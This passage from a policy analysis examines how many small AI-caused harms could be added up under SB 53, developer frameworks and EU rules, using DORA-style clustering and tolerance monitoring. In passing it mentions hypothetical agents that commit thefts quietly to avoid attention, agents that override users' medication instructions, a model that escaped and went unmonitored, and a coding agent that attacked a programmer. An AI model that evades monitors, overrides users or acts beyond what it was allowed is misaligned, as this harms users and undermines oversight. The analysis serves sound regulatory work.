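New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, so their answers should match the SB 53 column. Anthropic's "plain meaning" of catastrophic risk doesn't include a single-event requirement, and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" could in principle happen through many small steps. But none of the four cases would destabilize the world. The EU's definition of systemic risk doesn't have a single-incident requirement either. Under the EU's reporting rules, there is little need to add deaths together, because one death can already be a serious incident.

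### Adding up a year of cybercrime

The small thefts are hypothetical, but in July 2026 Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate a real total of this kind. They calculated how much a highly capable model might add to the world's yearly cybercrime losses if the public could use it.

They apply their formula *N* × *P* × *h* (attempts, success rate and harm per success) to each type of attack, once for a world without AI and once for a world with it, and add up the differences:

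additional harm = sum over attack types of (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁ − *N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀)

The 1 marks the world with AI and the 0 the world without it.

An example with made-up numbers shows how small crimes can dominate the sum:

| Type of attack | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (fake messages that trick people) | 10 million attempts × 1% × $2,000 = $200 million | 12 million × 1.5% × $2,000 = $360 million | $160 million |
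| Break-ins at large companies | 1,000 attempts × 5% × $2 million = $100 million | 1,100 × 10% × $2 million = $220 million | $120 million |

The total increase is $280 million, even though no single attack costs more than $2 million. Phishing contributes more than the break-ins do, because there is so much of it.

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI. They divide this among ten types of attack and five tiers of attacker, from unskilled criminals to states. In their model, AI increases the number of attempts and, for all but the top two tiers, the success rate, but it doesn't change the harm from each success.

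The model is assumed to be as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The main evidence for that model's ability is a test in which an AI agent must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than two steps on average, with a smaller computing budget. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

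Unrestricted public access would cause an estimated $67.9 billion in additional harm a year. About 73% of that, or $49.65 billion, comes from the two lowest tiers of attacker, who use phishing, fake business emails and common malware. More skilled attackers account for the other $18.25 billion.

Anterola and colleagues compare their estimated total with SB 53's $1 billion figure. Most of the harm comes from small crimes that each fall far short of $1 billion, so they conclude that the comparison "points to aggregate exposure, not to crossing SB-53 itself". SB 53 sets no threshold for total annual harm, so a developer could accept their estimate in full and still truthfully say that it had found no catastrophic risk.

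OpenAI's definition has no time limit. At $67.9 billion a year, the total would exceed $200 billion in just under three years if OpenAI counted the years together, but never if the count restarted each January.

The $67.9 billion figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Its inputs are the researchers' own estimates, except for the baseline and the test results. The baseline is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The result is proportional to the baseline, so that range alone gives results from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The baseline also includes companies' spending on defense, which isn't property damage under SB 53.

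The 73% share is no more reliable, because Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for each type of attack so that they would add up to $500 billion. They acknowledge that the dominance of common crime is a modeling choice rather than a finding.

They also leave out AI's benefits for defenders. Email providers already use AI to filter phishing, and a model that finds software flaws can help companies fix them. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if such defenses prevented half of the additional harm from common crime, and to $18.25 billion if they prevented all of it. To bring the total below $1 billion, defenders would also have to do much better against skilled attackers.

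Who gets access matters at least as much as these uncertainties. To bring the yearly total below $1 billion, a company would have to cut criminals' access to the model to about 1.5% of what unrestricted public access allows. Identity checks and monitoring might achieve this, but the researchers had no data on whether any existing system does. Keeping the model inside the company was the only option that clearly met the target.

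Even Anterola and colleagues don't propose that a dollar total should trigger safeguards. Their lowest trigger is a model's ability to complete the whole simulated attack at all, measured with a fixed computing budget and number of attempts. They say this trigger would stay the same even if the dollar figures changed. A test result is much easier to check than a sum with dozens of uncertain inputs, but under this approach the best-developed estimate of accumulated harm is only a reason to set a capability threshold.

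### Why lawmakers might prefer a single incident

The biggest difficulty for any rule that adds up all harm is that the total grows with the number of users. Suppose a chatbot has 900 million users, and each year it materially contributes to a serious injury for one in ten million of them. That is 90 people, well above SB 53's threshold of 50. If California deleted the words "single incident" and the list of causes, nearly every widely used model would count as a catastrophic risk, and the term would no longer distinguish dangerous models from popular ones.

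The money threshold would be just as easy to reach. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a model that raised that cost by 0.2% would add $1 billion. Nobody could measure such a small change, let alone show which company's model had caused it.

A single incident is also easier to investigate. After the hospital attack, experts could examine one set of computer logs. The small thefts would leave 100,000 sets. Many victims wouldn't know that an AI agent had fooled them, and some of the agents might have used another company's model. Theft of any size is also already a crime, so leaving small thefts out of SB 53 doesn't make them legal.

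These objections to adding up everything are serious, but the single-incident rule goes too far in the other direction. AI makes it easy to do a small thing millions of times, so a law that ignores volume misses one of the main ways AI could increase crime, the one OpenAI describes at its High threshold. The rule also treats a theft of $1.2 billion from one bank very differently from the same amount stolen in many small thefts. Yet thieves often have good reason to keep each theft small, and an AI agent told to make money without attracting attention might well do the same.

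Lawmakers could largely avoid both problems by counting *related* incidents together, as California's drafts did in June 2024 and July 2025. A "scheme, or course of conduct" would probably include 100,000 thefts by agents that shared a goal, a method and a bank account. It would exclude 90 unrelated injuries among 900 million users, so a model's popularity alone wouldn't make it a catastrophic risk.

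People would still argue about which incidents were related. The separate deaths came from the same fault in the model, but the agents weren't carrying out a plan, so someone who cares mainly about punishing schemes wouldn't count them together. For safety, a shared fault seems the better reason to group incidents, since fixing it would prevent all of them.

### Indirect routes to an obligation

Small incidents that don't add up to a catastrophe can still lead to duties when they are evidence that a company's safeguards are inadequate or its estimates are wrong.

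OpenAI's promise to review safeguards that aren't working doesn't depend on evidence of severe harm. For example, OpenAI says it might claim that its monitors will stop malicious users "before they have achieved an unacceptable scale of harm". If a gang committed thousands of small thefts with one account, that would be good evidence against the claim, even if the thefts totaled far less than $200 billion.

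The rate of failure matters more here than the total. Suppose OpenAI believed that its monitors blocked 99.9% of attempted thefts, and agents made 10 million attempts in a year. It would expect about 10,000 to succeed. If 100,000 succeeded, the monitors would be missing ten times as many as OpenAI had assumed, and it would have reason to doubt how well they stopped more dangerous attacks. To calculate the failure rate, OpenAI would need to know the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.

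OpenAI has promised only to review its safeguards, and its Safety Advisory Group could conclude that they are still good enough. The promise also covers only safeguards against severe harm in the areas that OpenAI tracks. The separate deaths would be strong evidence that the model manages medication badly, but they wouldn't show that its safeguards against biological weapons had failed.

European rules give incidents a slightly clearer role. In its governance framework, OpenAI promises to do a new risk assessment and update its report on a model, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". It gives a serious incident as an example of when this might happen. Since a single death can count as a serious incident in the EU, the first of the separate deaths might be enough to prompt a new assessment.

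A company may act on an incident well below its severity threshold, as OpenAI did in August 2026. The Hugging Face breach hurt nobody and cost little, but OpenAI named it and Astra's possible Critical rating as the two developments that had underscored the growing risks of AI. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company paused training for about two weeks and introduced a system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

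It's impossible to tell how much of this OpenAI would have done because of the breach alone, since Astra's capabilities would have required stricter safeguards anyway. OpenAI was also responding to a single incident that made headlines around the world, and 100,000 small thefts might attract much less attention.

Many small incidents can also raise the chance of a large one, which does count under SB 53. Suppose each of 100,000 unsupervised cyberattacks has a one-in-a-million chance of spreading out of control and causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The chance of at least one doing so is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%. The single-incident rule doesn't exclude this risk, because the harm would come from one attack. A developer that knew its model was involved in so many attacks would struggle to argue that a 9.5% chance was not "material". The small thefts probably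 wouldn't qualify this way, because tricking one person out of $12,000 could hardly lead to a billion-dollar loss.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. If a company kept claiming that its monitors reliably stopped autonomous attacks after thousands had got past them, California's attorney general could use those attacks as evidence that the claim was misleading. The company would have a defense if it had made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances, but that defense would become harder to maintain as incidents accumulated.

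Small incidents would most directly add up to an obligation if a developer included a rule for counting them together in the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. For example, a company could promise to repeat its assessment of loss-of-control risk whenever confirmed thefts by agents built on its models exceeded $100 million in twelve months. If the small thefts happened at a steady rate, they would exceed that amount about a month into the year. If the company then did nothing, the attorney general could sue, even though SB 53 has no rule for adding up thefts.

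The promise would need careful wording because SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and a company might argue in court that a promise about small thefts wasn't part of its framework. Requiring a new assessment of catastrophic risk when the thefts reach a certain total would mostly address that argument.

OpenAI's governance framework has no such rule, and a company has little reason to volunteer one. As Anterola and colleagues point out, SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks, not for missing a common standard, so a developer that promises more than its competitors has more ways to break the law. The maximum penalty is small for a large developer, but a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise could do it much more harm by damaging its reputation. A developer could also remove a rule it regretted, as long as it published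 the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

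## Ways to detect and count accumulated harm

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks and other financial firms to add up minor failures in their computer systems. Several failures with the same cause can count as one major incident that the firm must report. In this method, called clustering, a firm or regulator groups incidents that share a root cause and occur within a set period, then judges their combined harm.

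Clustering suits harm that comes in separate incidents. For ongoing harm, such as chatbots encouraging the delusions of a small share of users every day, regulators could use tolerance monitoring. They would establish the harm's normal rate, or baseline, and act when the rate rises beyond a set limit.

### How DORA combines incidents

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out when an incident is major. It must affect a critical service and cross at least two of six thresholds, although a malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss is enough by itself. Four of the six are easy to express in numbers:

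| Effect | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Customers affected | More than 10% of the service's customers, or more than 100,000 |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for a critical service |
| Geographic spread | Two or more EU member states |
| Cost to the firm | More than €100,000 |

The other two concern damage to the firm's reputation and to its data.

For incidents that fall short of this, the procedure is as follows:

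1. Once a month, the firm looks for recurring incidents.
2. It groups those that have the same apparent root cause and have happened at least twice within six months.
3. It checks whether the group as a whole meets the test for a major incident.
4. If so, it treats them as one major incident and reports the information in combined form, as Springlex's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025) sets out.

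Suppose a bank with two million customers installs a faulty update, and its payment app fails three times in four months. Each failure lasts 30 minutes, affects 40,000 different customers and costs €45,000. No single failure crosses a threshold in the table, but together they affect 120,000 customers and cost €135,000. Those totals cross two of the thresholds, so the bank has to report the failures even if nobody complained.

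The European Commission's reason for the rule is that recurring incidents can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. The smallest firms are exempt. A separate EU cybersecurity regulation for cloud providers, social networks and some other digital companies has a narrower version. According to Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024), it has the same six-month period and root-cause condition but adds up only financial losses.

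DORA's cost threshold is thousands of times lower than the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. A low threshold is easier to justify in a reporting law, because a firm that crosses it has to send a report but doesn't have to withdraw its product.

But the consultancy Protiviti objects in *DORA Compliance* that, under the rule, a firm must analyze the cause of every incident, even the trivial ones, to know which share a cause. It expects firms to find this unfeasible and to choose which incidents to examine. If they skip the smallest, they will miss some of the patterns the rule is meant to find.

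The number of reports seems manageable. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). That average doesn't measure the hours firms spent on incidents they didn't have to report. The EU's financial supervisors, the ESAs (2026), also want the data to be more reliable and easier to compare.

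### Clustering for AI incidents

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, adapt this idea to AI. They want to know when an incident is serious enough for governments to respond together. Their method starts by asking whether a new incident shares a root cause with an earlier incident or near miss, and they distinguish three kinds of cause:

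| Root cause | Example | Time allowed between incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Two products use the same faulty model or dataset | About 30 days |
| Contextual | Different companion chatbots draw users into the same kind of dependence | About 60 days |
| Capability | Models from different companies all flatter their users | About 90 days |

The periods differ because a fault in shared software tends to show up everywhere quickly, while a pattern across companies emerges only as separate reports accumulate. If incidents have the same cause and happen close enough in time, assessors add up the harm and treat them as one incident.

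How a rule groups incidents over time can matter as much as the length of the period it uses. In the earlier example, medication agents override their users' instructions 60 times in a year, causing one death each time. If the deaths are evenly spaced, a fixed 30-day period contains about 5 of them and a fixed six-month period contains 30. Neither count exceeds SB 53's threshold of 50. Gomez and colleagues use a rolling window, which adds each incident to the cluster if it comes soon enough after the previous one. The deaths are about six days apart, so all 60 count together. Similarly, for the year of small thefts, a fixed six-month period includes $600 million in losses, while a rolling window includes the full $1.2 billion.

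DORA's wording, "at least twice within 6 months", doesn't make clear which approach applies. California's lawmakers would have to be more precise. If they copied DORA's rule with a fixed six-month period and kept their own thresholds, neither the deaths nor the thefts would qualify.

A rolling window can also split related incidents into separate clusters. A five-week pause halfway through the year would divide the medication deaths into two clusters of about 30. Gomez and colleagues encountered this problem with a Russian influence campaign, which investigators pieced together months or years after some of its parts occurred. By then the windows had closed, and the method has no way to reopen them. It would be sensible to let assessors reopen a cluster when new evidence links old incidents.

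### The stress test

Clustering is one of eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues apply in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident? If not, discard it.
2. Is the AI system in scope?
3. Did AI give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a dangerous model's weights leak, or has the developer lost control? If so, escalate immediately, even if nobody has been hurt.
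4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If so, assess the cluster as a whole.
5. Has the harm in any category reached level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic")? If so, escalate.
6. Does the incident's spread across borders call for international coordination? If so, escalate.
7. Does any irreversible harm have consequences for other countries? If so, escalate.
8. Was it a near miss that could happen to other systems? If so, send an alert.

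Escalating an incident means calling for an international response, while an alert only shares information or offers support. The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Severe harm |
| Grok's sexualized images | Escalate | Spread of the cluster across borders |
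| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Spread of the cluster across borders |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Severe harm from the cluster |
| Network of websites plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Severe harm from the cluster |
| Exposed database with 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert | Could be severe if it became common |
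| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed use of AI |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police before a school shooting | Discard | AI wasn't treated as a cause |

Clustering contributed to four of the five escalations. A single fake image usually harms one person in one country and would probably not have called for an international response. Once the researchers treated the Grok images as one incident, they could cite investigations in twelve jurisdictions. Confirmed harm in two jurisdictions is enough to meet their sixth criterion.

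The severity criterion worked much less well. In the paper's main results, the Grok images and psychological harm from chatbots reached only level 3, in several categories, so they were escalated only because they spread across borders. But an appendix rates the combined psychological harm at level 4. It rates the images at level 3, while the discussion puts them at level 4 or 5 in aggregate.

These inconsistencies probably all arise because the scale has no rule for adding up this kind of harm. Assessors can count deaths and compare the total with a threshold, but nobody has said how many humiliating images at level 2 make one incident at level 4. The levels are rankings, so assessors can't simply add them. The scale also doesn't adjust for child victims, even though the law treats sexual images of children very differently.

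DORA offers a way around part of this problem. Its test is how many separate thresholds an incident has crossed, so customers, hours and euros don't have to be converted into a single score. An AI rule could similarly treat level 3 in, say, three categories as equivalent to level 4 in one. Both cases might then have escalated on severity, but someone would still have to decide what counts as level 3 for distress or loss of dignity.

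The test also covered only ten incidents, which the researchers chose, and other assessors might have judged them differently. The military case doesn't fit the method as written, because the second criterion excludes no area of use. The test is therefore better evidence of where such criteria are hard to apply than of how accurate they are.

### Harms that are always present

Psychological harm exposed a more basic problem, which is that any chatbot used worldwide will always meet the criterion about borders, because some users will be in distress in more than one country. Gomez and colleagues point out that a permanent emergency soon loses its meaning, but that officials who get used to the harm and ignore it won't notice when it gets worse.

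One proposal is to borrow from finance, where regulators expect some fraud every day and step in when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. The trigger for intervention could be a sudden jump in harm, a steady rise over several weeks, or a rate above a fixed limit.

They also cite the Bank of England's rules on "impact tolerances", which are a weaker precedent. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, requires each firm to decide how much disruption to an important service is tolerable. The firm must express this limit as a length of time, such as 24 hours, and may add other measures, such as the number of failed payments.

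To set its tolerance for disruption, a firm imagines longer and longer interruptions to a service until one would endanger the firm or, for the most important firms, the country's financial stability. If a five-day interruption would do that, the tolerance has to be shorter than five days. Firms must assume the disruption will happen, however likely or unlikely it is.

However, the Prudential Regulation Authority tells firms not to consider how often disruptions occur, because the tolerance applies to "a single disruption". A bank with a 24-hour tolerance could lose a service for 23 hours every week without exceeding it, though it would surely get into trouble under other rules. So an impact tolerance is closer to SB 53's single-incident rule than to a limit on the rate of harm. AI regulators could still usefully copy the practice of setting a clear limit in advance, on the assumption that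 something will go wrong.

### A tolerance rule for an invented chatbot

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users. Each week, its developer uses a classifier, a model that sorts conversations, to find users whose delusions the chatbot encouraged that week. For six months, the classifier flags a steady baseline of 20 users in every 100,000, or 20,000 people a week. The developer must notify a regulator and investigate if the rate stays above 25 in 100,000 for two weeks in a row.

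| What happens | Flagged per 100,000 users | People flagged per week | Does the rule fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 20 | 20,000 | No |
| The number of users doubles | 20 | 40,000 | No |
| An update makes the chatbot too agreeable | 30 | 30,000 | Yes, after two weeks |
| A worse update, withdrawn after a week | 40, then 20 | 40,000, then 20,000 | No |
| A new classifier, with no change in the chatbot | 27 | 27,000 | Yes, wrongly |
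| A bad update and a weaker classifier | 20 | 20,000 | No, though harm has risen by half |

A rule based on a rate avoids the problem that popular products cross any fixed total. But if a product's user base doubles and the rate stays the same, twice as many people are affected without triggering the rule. The rule also doesn't establish whether 20,000 people a week was acceptable to begin with.

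The two-week condition prevents false alarms from brief fluctuations, but by the time the agreeable update triggers the rule, the developer has flagged 20,000 more people than usual. The update withdrawn after a week also leads to 20,000 extra people being flagged, but the regulator never hears about it. A second limit, such as 35 in any single week, would catch that case.

The last two rows show how a change in measurement can mislead everyone. The flagged rate has two parts:

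flagged rate = (share of real cases caught × true rate) + false alarms

Suppose the true rate is also 20 in 100,000. The original classifier catches 80% of real cases and adds 4 false alarms per 100,000 users, so it flags 0.8 × 20 + 4 = 20 per 100,000. The new one catches 95% but adds 8 false alarms, so it flags 0.95 × 20 + 8 = 27. This increase triggers the rule even though the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed.

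An error in the other direction is more dangerous. If the true rate rises by half, to 30, as the developer adopts a classifier that catches only 60% of cases and adds 2 false alarms, the flagged rate is 0.6 × 30 + 2 = 20. The figures look stable even though more people are being harmed. This could happen by accident, but a developer that wanted to avoid an investigation would have a reason to prefer the weaker classifier.

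When a developer replaces a classifier, it can correct for the difference in counts by running the old and new ones on the same conversations for a few weeks. If the old one still finds 20 cases while the new one finds 27, the developer can raise the baseline to 27 and the limit to about 34. Clinicians could also label a fixed set of conversations so outsiders can check how many cases each classifier misses.

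Small samples also cause false alarms. If the developer checked only 100,000 users a week, it would expect to flag 20, but chance alone would produce more than 25 in about one week in nine. Two such weeks in a row would occur about every 20 months, so a small company would occasionally have to investigate an increase that was due to chance. Chance would have little effect if the developer checked all 100 million users.

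The rule can miss slow growth if the developer keeps updating the baseline. With a fixed baseline, a flagged rate that grows by 2% a month passes 25 in the twelfth month. But if the baseline is always the average of the previous three months, each month's rate is only about 4% above it and the rule never fires, even though the rate doubles in three years. A developer that compares each model's dangerous abilities only with those of the previous model makes the same mistake. The baseline should therefore stay fixed unless the method of measurement changes.

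### Showing that the chatbot caused the harm

Even a real rise might have another cause. More people might develop delusions after a frightening news event, or a new group of users might be more vulnerable. Investigators usually can't know what would have happened to any one person without the chatbot. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking instead for patterns of conversation that lead to harm unusually often.

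A developer can go further by giving an update to a random one million users and comparing them with another million who keep the old version. If it flags 300 people in the updated group and 200 in the other, the difference is far too large to be chance, so the update almost certainly caused it. The developer still couldn't say which of the 300 would have been fine without the update. A court deciding one family's claim needs to know that, though a regulator can decide whether to order a fix without knowing.

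Clustering has the same problem to a lesser degree. If the medication agents share a fault that can be reproduced, engineers can trace each death to it with some confidence. A shared capability, such as a tendency to flatter users, is much weaker evidence that any particular breakdown or suicide had the same cause.

### Who holds the data and sets the limits

Developers can see what their models do but often can't see what happens to users afterward. Doctors and police see the victims but rarely have access to the conversations. Gomez and colleagues add that developers usually see the warning signs first and have the least reason to report them, so they argue that reporting should be mandatory. Their argument is a good one, because a tolerance rule that relied on voluntary reports would tend to count mainly the harm reported by the most conscientious companies.

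Each company also chooses what to measure. OpenAI has published the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania, and Anthropic has published the share of conversations that could distort a user's beliefs. Nobody can tell from these figures which company's chatbot does more harm. Gomez and colleagues infer that the companies treat their current rates as acceptable. That inference seems too strong, since OpenAI described its efforts to improve when it published its figures. However, neither company has said what rate would be too high.

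If each developer set its own baseline, the developer with the highest rate of harm would get the highest limit. Under a rule that triggers an investigation when the rate rises by more than 25%, a chatbot that started at 60 flagged users per 100,000 could reach 75 without being investigated, while one that started at 20 would be investigated at 26. A common maximum would fix this, but it requires common definitions. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend that governments, clinicians and developers first agree on categories of harm, then set up continuous monitoring, then choose limits. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) suggests starting with provisional definitions, even imperfect ones, and refining them with use.

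The British approach is a possible compromise while that work continues. Banks choose their own impact tolerances, but the rules specify what those tolerances must protect, and supervisors can question their choices. An AI regulator could likewise let each developer propose a limit and require the developer to explain why a higher rate would be unacceptable.

Causes that several developers share are harder to deal with. If models from three companies encourage the same dangerous behavior and each company learns of 20 serious injuries, none of them knows that the total is 60. Gomez and colleagues conclude that a single developer can reliably match only technical causes, and that a central body would have to look for the rest. Companies could start by sharing totals and trends through a group such as the Frontier Model Forum, without handing over conversations or trade secrets.

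They would still miss some patterns. Three of the four incidents in the Russian campaign left no useful trace in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found the connections, so a central body would also need their reports.

### What has been adopted so far

No AI developer, regulator or standards body appears to have adopted a numerical rule of either kind for general-purpose AI in 2026. In April, Gomez and colleagues wrote that no AI framework had yet incorporated the principle behind tolerance monitoring. They found that the EU's Code of Practice gives companies a way to look for patterns after release but doesn't set a level at which a pattern requires action.

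The EU's AI Act comes closest to clustering with its definition of a "widespread infringement", which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidelines on serious incidents. One operator's acts can qualify if they harm people's collective interests in at least three member states at once and share features such as "the same unlawful practice". This groups many small harms without requiring a minimum number of victims. But it excludes harmful patterns that no law forbids, and it doesn't measure whether a harm is growing.

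The slow start is partly because the field is new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that no form of AI incident reporting had been widely implemented and that there was little guidance on how to organize it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most existing standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models.

Clustering by technical cause would be the easiest method to start with, because a developer can do it with its own records and DORA provides tested wording. Tolerance monitoring needs more preparation, but a developer with a working classifier could publish its monthly rate long before anyone agreed on a limit.

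DORA's duties to manage, classify and report incidents apply to financial firms, not to their technology suppliers, according to Fieldfisher's *ICT incident management, classification and reporting under DORA*. If an AI agent repeatedly disrupted a bank's services, the bank might have to add up the failures and report them, but the company that built the agent would not have to.
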